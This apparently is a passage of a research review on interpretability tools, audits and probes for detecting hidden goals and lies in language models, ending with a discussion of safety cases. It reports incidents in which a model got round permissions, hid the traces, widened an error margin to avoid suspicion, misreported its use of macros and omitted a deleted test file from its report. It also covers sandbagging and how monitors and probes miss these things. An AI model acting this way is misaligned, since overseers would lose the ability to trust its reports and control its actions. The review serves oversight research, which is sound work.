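An explanation that identifies the real cause of a behaviour should help predict what happens when someone changes that cause. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted.

An AI investigator looked for unexpected answers to prompts taken mostly from real conversations, then edited the prompts to find out what had caused those answers. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the two parameters a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

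Another AI model then had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. It always saw the original conversation, and in some trials it could also make up to five queries to one of three tools:

- an SAE with labelled features
- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words

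An edit counted as changing the behaviour if it moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by at most 15.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either model under study, whichever of the three model families the predictor came from. The tools sometimes supplied useful information, but sometimes missed the cause or misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output described that part of the prompt as causing the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

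The same kinds of tools have clearly helped investigators find secrets in test models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow training leaves an obvious trace, because the secret shows up in the activations even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Something in the prompt caused the ordinary behaviours they studied, so the cause didn't stand out. A hidden goal that arose by accident might leave a trace like that of a planted goal, or a much less conspicuous one.

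The tools could read the activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. The result is therefore a reason to distrust explanations based only on which features are active, but it has little bearing on explanations that researchers have tested by intervening.

### What happened inside Claude Mythos Preview

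Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) applies these methods to misconduct that nobody had planted. The company released the model only to selected partners for cyber defence, but its staff had used earlier versions widely. A few dozen significant incidents occurred during that use, nearly all with the earlier versions.

Researchers examined some of these incidents, along with episodes from training. They used SAE features and an activation verbalizer, a model that describes activations in words, much like the tools in Karvonen's test. Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can make up details.

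| What the model did | What the tools showed at the time |
|---|---|
| It lacked the credentials to sign some code, so it searched another program's memory for them. | Features for security risks and unsafe code |
| A safety filter blocked a dangerous setting, so it left a place in the script for the user to add the setting later. | Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations, but the verbalizer described the workaround as legitimate |
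| It lacked permission to edit some files, so it wrote code that got round the restriction and then erased itself. | Features for strategic manipulation and concealed actions, and a verbalizer description of a cleanup to avoid detection |
| It came across an answer by accident in records that it was not supposed to read. It submitted the answer with a deliberately widened margin of error. | Features for cheating, avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation |
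| It used macros after the user had ruled them out, and added an unused variable stating that it had not. | Verbalizer descriptions of a trick to fool a checker |

A label such as "secrecy" is not enough evidence of a hidden goal, as the blocked setting shows. The model explained in a comment that the user should add the setting, so it was hardly keeping the plan secret. Anthropic interprets the features as registering an attempt to get round a check, but not as showing that the model represented this as wrong.

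The accidental answer is better evidence. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that happened to reveal the answer, but they became active once the answer appeared. Features for avoiding suspicion were active as the model chose its margin of error. However, the model had also written that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". That sentence alone could have activated these features, so they add little to the transcript. The internal evidence adds more in the case of the macros, because the model wrote nothing about a checker.

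It would also help to know how often these features are active when nothing is wrong. During training, Anthropic flagged transcripts in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set, then filtered out those in which the model was only reading or writing fiction about the topic. In one fairly innocent transcript that remained, the model's task involved deleting files, but a bug left it without a tool to do so, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it planned this.

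### What changed when researchers intervened

Anthropic studied destructive actions, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep, by cutting off real transcripts just before the action. Researchers then had the model continue from that point many times, with and without changes to its activations.

Strengthening directions for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Strengthening frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect, as did strengthening a "cautious" or "perfectionist" character. Someone going by the labels alone would probably have predicted the emotions' effects incorrectly.

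In the case of the missing credentials, strengthening and weakening the feature for unsafe and risky code both made the model search for credentials less. When the feature was strengthened, the model more often refused and called the task unsafe. When it was weakened, the model went about the task in ordinary ways. In some other situations, strengthening a feature of this kind a little increased the misconduct, while strengthening it a lot led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and something negative about it. A strongly active "concealment" feature might therefore help a model conceal something or help prevent the concealment.

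In one Anthropic experiment, researchers weakened directions related to being tested or watched. As a control, they weakened unrelated directions, such as the difference between a sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. Weakening the test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with users' harmful requests, but increased deception only slightly. Weakening the unrelated directions had smaller effects on misaligned behaviour or no clear effect.

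The system card reports which features were active in the cases of the self-erasing code and the widened margin, but it describes no experiment that changed those features. Anthropic also states that it did not test whether the hidden reasoning about a checker affected the model's output. The concealment features were active when concealment occurred, but nobody has shown that they helped cause it.

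### Whether the incidents point to a goal

Anthropic found no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unacceptable means rather than pursuing an unrelated hidden goal. During training, for example, the model bypassed network restrictions in about 0.01% of episodes, and each time used the access only for the task. Automated monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, and none by the final version.

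The company considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far but does not conclude that it is safe. It thinks the model probably also poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any of its models so far, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

A model could aim to appear to succeed, whether or not it has succeeded. This aim falls between finishing the task and pursuing something unrelated to it. It would explain the false statement about macros and the widened margin of error, and it would be a hidden goal if it steered the model's behaviour across situations.

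The evidence for such an aim is mixed. Anthropic compared the finished model with the version that had only learned to predict text, by having both continue transcripts cut off just before a misaligned action. The finished model cheated on tasks more often but concealed things slightly less often. If the aim were strong, concealment should be much more common. A better test would use tasks where a result can look successful without being correct. For instance, a user could tell the model that an automatic checker is faulty and that only the correct result matters. If the model still sacrificed the correct result to satisfy the checker, in many different kinds of task, the evidence for this aim would be much stronger.

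### How much evidence a claim needs

Gupta and colleagues argue that research on human-like misconduct in AI systems often makes claims that go beyond its evidence. They distinguish evidence about what a model does, what effects its behavior has, and why it behaves that way. A claim about intentions is about why a model behaves as it does, so it needs experiments that change the supposed cause and rule out other explanations.

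Measurements of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow material makes it behave badly more generally, can easily mislead. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers with different AI judges and cut-offs, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on unpopular but harmless tastes in art and design, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. A similar rate after training on harmful material would therefore be weak evidence that the harmful content was responsible.

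By this standard, the cover-ups in Mythos Preview are well established as behaviour. Anthropic goes further and writes that internal signs indicate that earlier versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The active features are reasonable evidence of this if "aware" means only that the model represented its actions as deceptive. The word could also mean that this representation guided the actions, and evidence for that is missing.

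Gupta and colleagues discuss the objection that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous, as it was with tobacco. They reply that evidence about behaviour can justify monitoring and other safeguards, as long as nobody describes weak evidence as strong.

A better defence of Anthropic's approach is that researchers have to study rare misconduct from the few cases they have. For both the self-erasing code and the widened margin, several signs agree, including the model's behaviour, its active features and the verbalizer's output. In the case of the accidental answer, the timing also fits. This evidence is good enough to take the cases seriously and publish them.

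But the signs are not independent, because the SAE and the verbalizer both use the model's activations, which partly reflect the text it has just written. Researchers could still run an experiment even though the behavior is rare. They could cut off the transcript just before the model chose its margin of error, weaken the features for avoiding suspicion, and generate hundreds of continuations. If the margin usually became narrower, or the model wrote that it had seen the answer, and unrelated changes had no such effect, the features probably helped to produce the cover-up. Anthropic had already used this method to study destructive actions.

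All the internal evidence about Mythos Preview came from features that researchers had labelled or activations that the verbalizer could describe, not from how much remained unexplained. In one case, the model deleted a test file and left this out of its report. The verbalizer mentioned grading at about 10% of the tokens, but the SAE showed no feature for grading. Anthropic suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature, and does not treat its absence as a sign that the model was hiding something.

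## What a search that finds no hidden goal shows

Anthropic found no significant evidence of a coherent misaligned goal in Claude Mythos Preview. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the search was to find such a goal if the model had one.

Researchers measure a search's success on test models that they have trained to have a known hidden goal or behaviour, because they can't check an auditor's answer about a goal that nobody knows about.

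### The value of a hit and a miss

Suppose a search flags 40% of models with hidden goals and 2% of models without them. A flag then multiplies the odds that a model has a hidden goal by 40/2, or 20. The search finds nothing in 60% of models with hidden goals and 98% of models without them, so a clean result multiplies those odds by 60/98, or about 0.6.

Suppose also that 1% of models have hidden goals. Among 10,000 models, the search flags 40 of the 100 that have one and 198 of the 9,900 that don't. A flagged model therefore has a 40/238 chance of having a hidden goal, or about 17%. The search clears the other 60 models with hidden goals and 9,702 without, so a cleared model has a 60/9,762 chance of having one, or about 0.6%.

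In general, a clean result multiplies the odds by:

(1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-positive rate)

If the false-positive rate stays at 2% and the prior at 1%, the hit rate has these effects:

| Hit rate | A flag multiplies the odds by | A clean result multiplies the odds by | Probability of a hidden goal after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| 40% | 20 | 0.61 | 0.61% |
| 90% | 45 | 0.10 | 0.10% |
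| 99% | 49.5 | 0.01 | 0.01% |

Raising a search's hit rate from 40% to 99% makes a flag about two and a half times as strong, but a clean result about 60 times as strong. A mediocre search can still be worth running because a flag can be useful evidence even when a clean result is weak evidence. False positives weaken both results. If a search with a 40% hit rate also flagged 40% of harmless models, neither a flag nor a clean result would change the odds.

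Repeating the same search provides less evidence than running independent searches would, because repeated searches tend to miss the same goals for the same reasons. If each search had an independent 40% chance of finding a hidden goal, five clean results would multiply the odds that one exists by about 0.09. But if half of all hidden goals affect only situations that the auditors never try, no number of repetitions can bring the probability of a hidden goal below about 0.5%. The auditors would do better to try new situations.

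### What a silent probe can't rule out

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a mathematical account of what a test can miss. A probe's readings divide a network's internal states into groups that share the same reading, a grouping Mahran calls a partition. The network may distinguish between states in the same group, so identical readings don't prove that two states are identical, although different readings do prove that they differ.

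Suppose a network's state consists of two numbers, x and y, and a probe measures only x + y. If the state is (1, 3) when the network answers honestly and (2, 2) when it conceals something, the probe will read 4 in both cases, and using it on more examples would not reveal the difference.

A second probe helps only if it separates states that the first one merges. A probe that read 2x + 2y would give 8 in both cases and add nothing. One that read x − y would give −2 and 0, and a researcher could then work out x and y from the sum and the difference. Several of the anomaly detectors described earlier add little to one another because they draw nearly the same distinctions.

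Mahran concludes that failing to find a distinction proves its absence only if the probe loses no information from the representation it reads, and only for that representation. Even after a perfect reading of one layer, the distinction could still be in another. Researchers can already copy every activation in a layer without losing anything, but they can't tell from a list of 4,000 numbers which differences matter.

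A search that finds no hidden goal can be evidence against one, even though it can't prove there is none. Suppose the search reads the sum of the two numbers in a network's state. Without a hidden goal, the state is (1, 3), so the reading is 4. With one, the state is equally likely to be (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3) or (1, 1), and only (2, 2) gives a reading of 4, a 25% chance. A reading of 4 therefore cuts the odds of a hidden goal to a quarter of what they were. But this calculation requires knowing how likely a hidden goal is to produce each state, which partition theory can't supply. Partition theory also treats readings as exact, while real ones are noisy.

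Tests of a model's answers have a similar limit. A model that draws every distinction a weaker model draws could, in principle, give exactly the weaker model's answers, and no test of answers alone could then tell the two apart. Mahran proves that such an imitation exists, but not that a real model could work it out or would use it. Researchers can get around the limit by changing the model. In an experiment that Mahran discusses, Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights. Noise usually makes a model worse, but when models were told to underperform, some amount of noise improved their scores in all 17 combinations of model and test.

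*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions and for certain training methods, someone could plant a backdoor in a classifier that no efficient inspection would detect, even with full access to the weights. Because such a classifier looks the same to efficient inspection with or without the backdoor, neither a clean result nor an unexplained part can change the odds that it has one. The proof covers what a malicious trainer could do, but not how often hidden goals arise.

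### Audits of models with planted secrets

In an early test, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to exploit reward models, then had teams investigate it without telling them its hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective.

Three of the four teams found the hidden goal, a success rate of 75%, but with only four attempts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. All four teams also studied the same model, so the result can't show how they would have done with a different goal.

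*AuditBench* runs many more audits by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The investigator chats with one of the 56 models, usually with the help of one extra tool, until it has written 25,000 tokens. It then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another AI model checks whether any are right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool, for a total of 896 audits per tool.

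| What the investigator could use | Share of audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many attempts to make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose first words the investigator's tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automatic testing program called Petri | 30.9% |
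| Chat, plus changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use another AI model to write varied prompts. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat.

Tools that read or change activations helped mainly with the models that were easiest to audit, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They lowered the rate by almost four percentage points on the models that were hardest to get a confession from. SAEs gave little benefit on any group, though they sometimes made a large difference on a single model. For example, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in one of 16 audits with chat alone, eight of 16 with an SAE, and up to 15 of 16 with other tools.

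A search can also fail after a tool produces a useful clue. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. The honesty tool caused a different problem. It often made models admit to misconduct they hadn't committed, so the investigator wasted time on false leads.

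Success also varied greatly between behaviours. With chat alone, the investigator found an undisclosed concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64. If we assume for simplicity that it never reported either behaviour in a model that lacked it, failing to find the concern for animal welfare would multiply the odds that a model has it by 0.06. Failing to find the habit of agreeing would multiply the odds of that habit by 0.73. An auditor who reports only that the search found nothing leaves out this difference.

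These success rates don't show how reliable a clean result from *AuditBench* would be, because the investigator never reports one. It has to submit ten guesses even if it has found nothing convincing, and one correct guess counts as success. In a real audit, somebody would have to decide which guesses to believe. They would probably reject some correct guesses, which would lower the success rate, and accept some wrong ones about harmless models. The success rates can't show how often they would accept wrong guesses about harmless models, because they come only from models with planted behaviours.

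Hit rates also go out of date as tools improve. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports better results on *AuditBench* than any of the earlier tools, using an add-on that trains models to report the behaviours they have learned. Auditors who rely on a clean result from the older tools may be overlooking a better search method.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a game that did include harmless models, some of them designed to test whether auditors would raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team of auditors tried to find which of five models were sandbagging, meaning that they concealed their true abilities in tests. In the first phase, the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two sandbagging models, so the only model they cleared was sandbagging.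 In the second phase, when they could also train the models, they found the sandbagging model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

Taylor and colleagues warn that such a small game can't provide reliable detection rates. Nor does it show that auditors always flag harmless models, particularly since these models were unusually difficult. But it shows that a serious effort can both miss models that are hiding something and flag harmless ones. Even with 160 person-hours for the first phase, the auditors' clean result gave no reassurance that a model was harmless.

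### Asking a model about its goals

A simpler way to look for a hidden goal is to ask the model about it. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested this on a model whose instructions gave it a hidden objective and told it to conceal it. Before training, the model never disclosed the objective, so its denials were not evidence that it had none. The researchers then trained it to report on itself. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives it reported with the share of its reports that were correct, rose from 0 to 0.98. The false-positive rate was between 0% and 1%.

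A hit rate of 97% and a false-positive rate of 1% would give that score if the test had equal numbers of models with and without hidden objectives. A denial would then multiply the odds of a hidden objective by about 0.03, a far larger reduction than any result from *AuditBench* could justify. However, the model could read its objective in its instructions, and it might not be able to describe a goal that came from training.

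Researchers can also look inside a model while it answers, for example by checking whether any feature labelled "deception" is active. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that such features were mostly inactive during obvious lies. They adapted a party game in which the model secretly led one faction and other players asked which side it was on. The model would probably lose if it told the truth. All 38 models lied at least once, although some played only a few times.

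Researchers examined one model's features during the game and found that those with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies. One labelled for secrecy was reliably active, but it would help detect lies only if it were usually inactive when players told the truth. In a Llama model, turning more than 100 deception-related features up or down didn't stop the lies. Turning down a feature for bananas with the same tool could stop the model mentioning them, so the tool was capable of changing the output.

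An inactive deception feature is therefore weak evidence of honesty, at least in this game. The activations may still contain the information. In a second task, about insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues compared activations on 149 prompts without relying on labels, and found a fairly clear separation between cases where the model made the trade and cases where it refused. Some of the features that differed most were for quantities in structured data and for securities regulation, so they may distinguish placing an order from declining one rather than deception from honesty. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

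Probes trained specifically to detect lies do better, but how much better depends on where the lies come from. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared lies that a prompt called for with lies that came from training. They made 13 models that discuss a secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One model, for example, writes in its reasoning that the user is female but answers that it has no idea of the user's gender.

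They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it correctly labels as honest. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector | Lies called for by a prompt | Lies from training |
|---|---|---|
| An existing probe that reads the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A new probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
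| A classifier that uses replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The researchers set each detector to raise false alarms on about 1% of ordinary text. If that rate held here, a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.65 would catch only 31% of lies, and a clean result would multiply the odds of a lie by 0.7. The existing probe would catch 5%, and a clean result from it would multiply the odds by 0.96. An AI judge that read the models' reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the secret.

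Cooney and colleagues also show that a small coding error can exaggerate the value of a clean result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that a probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. After a correction to the code that set the alarm threshold, the figure fell to 73.2%. A clean result from this probe would therefore multiply the odds that the model lied by about 0.27, not 0.04.

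### Eight models that deny their goals

Four months later, probes did much better on some of the same models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a statement that the model had good reason to know was false. Some of their probes also combined information from several layers and many words, while simpler probes use a single position in the text.

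They tested these probes on eight models with hidden goals, including seven from Cooney and colleagues. They asked each model about a goal it had and about goals it didn't have. The model denied them all in similar replies, but only its denial of the goal it had was false. They then added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's score for the reply "Yes" with its score for "No".

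The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight models (guessing would give 50%). It was 81% and 83% for two models with secret beliefs about the user's gender, and 63% for a model that deliberately did badly at maths.

The probes performed about as well as a much simpler measurement, which compared the probabilities the model gave to an admission and a denial in answer to the same question. Across the eight models, this comparison had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. The test also included only lies that an AI monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, although the probe itself worked without that reasoning. Lies that left no trace in the reasoning might have been harder to catch.

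The eighth model shows how much a clean result can depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to steer business customers towards renting computers from a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with customers on the free plan. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free customers. If the probe flagged nothing in a conversation with a business customer, the odds that the model had this goal would be multiplied by 0.06. The same result in a conversation with a free customer would leave the odds unchanged.

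The weights were the same in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model plays for free customers may, in a sense, believe that it has no such goal. Even if that description is wrong, an auditor who tested the model only as a free customer could use an excellent probe, find no hidden goal, and still not know how the model treats businesses.

This kind of search also requires somebody to think of the goal first. The researchers knew which goal to ask about, but a real auditor might have to ask about hundreds. At a false-positive rate of 2% per question, 100 questions would produce two false alarms on average in a harmless model. The auditor could set a stricter threshold, but that would lower the chance of detecting a real hidden goal, so finding nothing would be weaker evidence that the model has none.

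### Whether planted goals resemble real ones

Nearly all of these hit rates come from tests on secrets that researchers put into models or lies that they prompted models to tell. The rates would apply to a naturally arising hidden goal only if it were about as easy to find.

Some planted goals may be easier to find than a goal that developed gradually during ordinary training, which might be more diffuse. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that fine-tuning changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make the secrets in *AuditBench* easier to spot. Researchers also have to show that a test model believes what it denies, which is itself a way of detecting the lie. As Cooney and colleagues point out, this restricts them to lies that some method can already detect. A real model might also tell lies that no existing method can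 detect.

Planted goals could also be harder to find than goals a model developed itself, because a model trained directly to behave in a certain way need not reason about the behaviour, while a model that had worked out its own plan might reason about it openly. Taylor and colleagues think real sandbagging could be easier to detect for this reason, or harder if the model adapted to the auditors' methods. Cooney and colleagues add that a model pursuing a sophisticated plan over many conversations may need to be aware of its goal in most of them, which would give a detector more chances to detect the goal.

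Some test models may not be lying, because they may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to hide. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of test models and found limited evidence that most held such beliefs. A model could have learned only to give a certain answer. To test whether models held a belief about the user's gender, they asked for translations into languages such as French, where "I was very pleased" has different forms for men and women. An earlier model that was supposed to believe the user was female used masculine forms 23% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own models used the intended gender 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with the other. If a test model doesn't hold the belief, a detector that reports no lie may be right, and counting that result as a miss will make the measured hit rate too low.

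The model that did badly at maths shows how hard this is to settle. Cooney and colleagues report that on 94% of new maths questions, such models reasoned about underperforming on purpose, which looks like a belief the model holds in many situations. But when Hollinsworth and colleagues asked about the behaviour directly, the probe barely distinguished true denials from false ones. When they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the AUROC rose from 63% to 93%. They think the model may not represent its secret unless something in the conversation brings it up. If so, an auditor who relied on the probe would have missed the behaviour even though the probe was reading the model correctly.

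Hollinsworth and colleagues came closest to a natural test by using false statements that no researcher had planted. Models developed in China often repeat the Chinese government's position on politically sensitive subjects. The researchers asked such models 90 questions and had another AI model judge the answers. Their probes separated deceptive answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 98% for every model except the smallest. This is encouraging because the probes had been trained mostly on artificial examples. But the test included only answers that the judge considered clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, and repeating an official position, though a hidden behaviour, need not involve a hidden goal.

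Auditors can allow for this uncertainty by using a range of hit rates. Suppose a search finds 40% of planted goals with a 2% false positive rate, and its hit rate for goals that arise by themselves could be from 10% to 60%. A clean result would then multiply the odds of a hidden goal by between 0.92 and 0.41. From a prior of 1%, the probability of a hidden goal would fall to between 0.92% and 0.41%, which is only modest reassurance even at the highest hit rate.

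A better check would need a model in which ordinary training had produced a hidden goal and someone had discovered it by other means. Researchers could give auditors who didn't know about the discovery that model and similar ones with no known hidden goal, then count how often each search identified the model with the hidden goal. Cooney and colleagues note that nobody has real examples of the highly capable misaligned models that matter most, so for now any estimate of how often searches would succeed on such models is a guess based on models with planted goals.

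## Taking precautions without believing there is a hidden goal

If a search that detects 40% of hidden goals finds nothing, the probability that a model has one falls only from 1% to about 0.6%. The people who run the model therefore have to decide what to let it do without knowing whether it has a hidden goal. As with the gun at the firing range, they can decline to rely on the model being harmless without believing that it is dangerous.

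A bank can require two signatures on large transfers without believing that its staff are thieves. The rule keeps customers' money from depending on the honesty of any one employee.

### What a 1% probability can justify

Suppose a company wants a model to edit its payment software. It puts the probability of a hidden goal at 1%, and it assumes that such a goal would cause $200 million of losses over the next year. For $600,000, engineers could review every change the model makes, which would prevent 80% of those losses. (All these numbers are invented.)

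The expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size:

- without the review: 1% × $200 million = $2 million
- with the review: 1% × 20% × $200 million = $400,000, plus $600,000 for the review, which makes $1 million

The review halves the expected cost, so the company should pay for it. Hiring the engineers isn't evidence about the model, so the probability that it has a hidden goal stays at 1%.

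The review is worth its price if the probability is above 0.375%, because 0.375% × 80% × $200 million is $600,000. People who disagree widely about the model can therefore agree on the precaution. Someone who thinks the probability is 25% would pay for the review, and so would someone who thinks it is 1%. At 0.1%, the review would not be worth buying, since it would save only $160,000 on average.

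### Whether this would justify any precaution at all

One objection is that this reasoning has no limit. If the possible loss is $200 billion, or the end of humanity, even a tiny probability seems to justify an enormous expense. Nobody can fully explain a large network, so the probability never reaches zero, and it might seem that nobody should ever use one.

But precautions have drawbacks too, and some bring risks of their own. If the company stops using the model, people will have to write the payment software, and they make mistakes. If it uses a second model to check the first, that model will also have unexplained parts. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* rejects some precautions because of their drawbacks. One is the "quantilizer", which chooses at random from its best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one. This should make it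 less likely to find an extreme way of exploiting its instructions, but would also make it worse at everything else, so the paper doesn't expect the trade-off to be worthwhile.

The company should also apply the same standard to the model as to other risks. If there is a 1% chance that an engineer with the same access is dishonest, and the company is satisfied with having one colleague check that engineer's work, it needs a reason to demand more for the model. One possible reason is that the model could cause a larger loss. It can make changes much faster than a person, and every copy has the same weights, so a single hidden goal could affect thousands of tasks at once. The same standard can also call for more caution. A company that insures its offices against a flood with a probability of one in 500 can't dismiss a 1% risk merely because it is unlikely.

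Expected-loss calculations are hard to use when the possible loss is very large, because the result depends almost entirely on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends preparing for severe harms before they look likely, since people can't wait for a catastrophe to confirm the risk. But it prioritizes risks when there is a foreseeable way the necessary capabilities might arise, and leaves more speculative ones to later research. This cutoff is a practical judgement that doesn't follow from expected-loss calculations alone.

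Finally, the company can consider whether more evidence is worth buying before it pays for the review. Suppose it could commission an audit with a 90% hit rate and a 2% false-positive rate. A clean result would lower the probability of a hidden goal to about 0.1%, and the company could skip the review. It would pay for the review only if the audit flagged the model. On average, this plan would cost about $577,000 plus the price of the audit, compared with $1 million for the review alone, so the audit is worth up to about $423,000.

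More investigation is useful only if some possible result would change what people do. An audit with a 40% hit rate would not change whether the company pays for the review, because even a clean result would leave the probability at about 0.6%, which is still above 0.375%. The audit could still be worth something if a flag would lead the company to abandon the model.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The developer has to make the argument, and other people look for flaws in it. Engineers who design a bridge similarly have to show that it will carry the traffic. If their calculations are unfinished, the bridge shouldn't open, even if nobody claims that it would collapse. Likewise, if a developer can't complete a safety case for a model, the model shouldn't be deployed for that use, even if nobody claims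 that it has a hidden goal.

The developer may not have to explain the whole network. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes "inability" cases, which argue that a system lacks the skills to cause a certain harm, and cases that rely on testers who try hard to defeat the safeguards. It proposes both for misuse by people, but similar arguments could apply to a hidden goal. If a model can't find its way around a company's computer network even when testers ask it to, it probably couldn't do so for a purpose of its own. This argument is weaker if the model might be underperforming on purpose.

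Safety cases usually make a yes-or-no claim, such as that a system poses no unacceptable risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) argues that people should also be able to state their confidence in the claim as a probability, partly because this shows which doubts matter most and when the developer has done enough work. The payment company could use that probability to decide whether to pay for the review. If a safety case gave it 99% confidence that the model had no hidden goal, the review would still be worth paying for. The company would need more than 99.6% confidence to skip it.

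A safety case also helps only if the decision-maker understands it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that such understanding is becoming less common, because developers are in a hurry and AI tools can now write coherent-looking documents even when nobody understands the system. They propose that decision-makers write a statement of what they understand, what they don't, and whether the gaps matter. For example, it probably matters if nobody knows why a coding model sometimes skips a safety check, but probably not if nobody knows how it chooses variable names.

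Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. They considered the risk that the agent might be scheming. They found that they could apply the method, and it led them to change the system and the safety argument as they went. They also devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it isn't known whether they work.

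### How much interpretability can carry

Another kind of safety case would rest on understanding the model well enough to show that it has no dangerous goal. In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* judged that interpretability was very far from providing the confidence this would need. The paper suggests that working out the mathematics of the weights could give a lot of confidence, but nobody had yet done this for anything beyond toy language models. It adds that even "general" conclusions usually apply only to inputs like those in the training data.

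Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, is one of those authors, so his view isn't an independent second opinion, but he explains it in more detail. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) describes interpretability as one layer in a set of defences. Nanda used to believe it was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The argument for that earlier view, which people often associate with Amodei's essay, is that a deceptive model could fake its answers much more easily than its internal processes.

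Nanda now thinks this argument sets a standard for other methods that interpretability can't meet either. Researchers who look inside a model have to deal with superposition and with the errors of their tools, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. He doubts that any current approach will produce highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He is less certain about the distant future, since large numbers of advanced AI systems might do interpretability research by then.

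In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda also said he doesn't expect researchers ever to explain so much of a model that the unexplained part would be too small to contain deception.

An unreliable safeguard can still be useful if it catches what the others miss. Suppose a monitor reads a model's written reasoning and catches 90 of every 100 attempts at sabotage. A probe that catches 40 of the 100 would add nothing if the monitor also caught all 40. If it caught four of the ten that the monitor missed, it would cut undetected attempts from ten to six. Nanda hopes interpretability will help in this way, because its mistakes may differ from those of methods that look only at a model's inputs and outputs.

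Nanda does not appear to have changed his mind in 2026. In December 2025 he confirmed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It now works on more immediate safety problems and measures its progress on test tasks. The tools have improved since DeepMind made its judgement about safety cases in April 2025, but its own interpretability team has not moved towards complete explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also treats mechanistic interpretability as one method among many and warns that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

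### Bounding a part that nobody understands

Researchers can sometimes show, without finding out what an unexplained part does, that it doesn't matter. They work out the largest effect it could have, assume it has that effect in the most harmful direction, and check whether their conclusion still holds.

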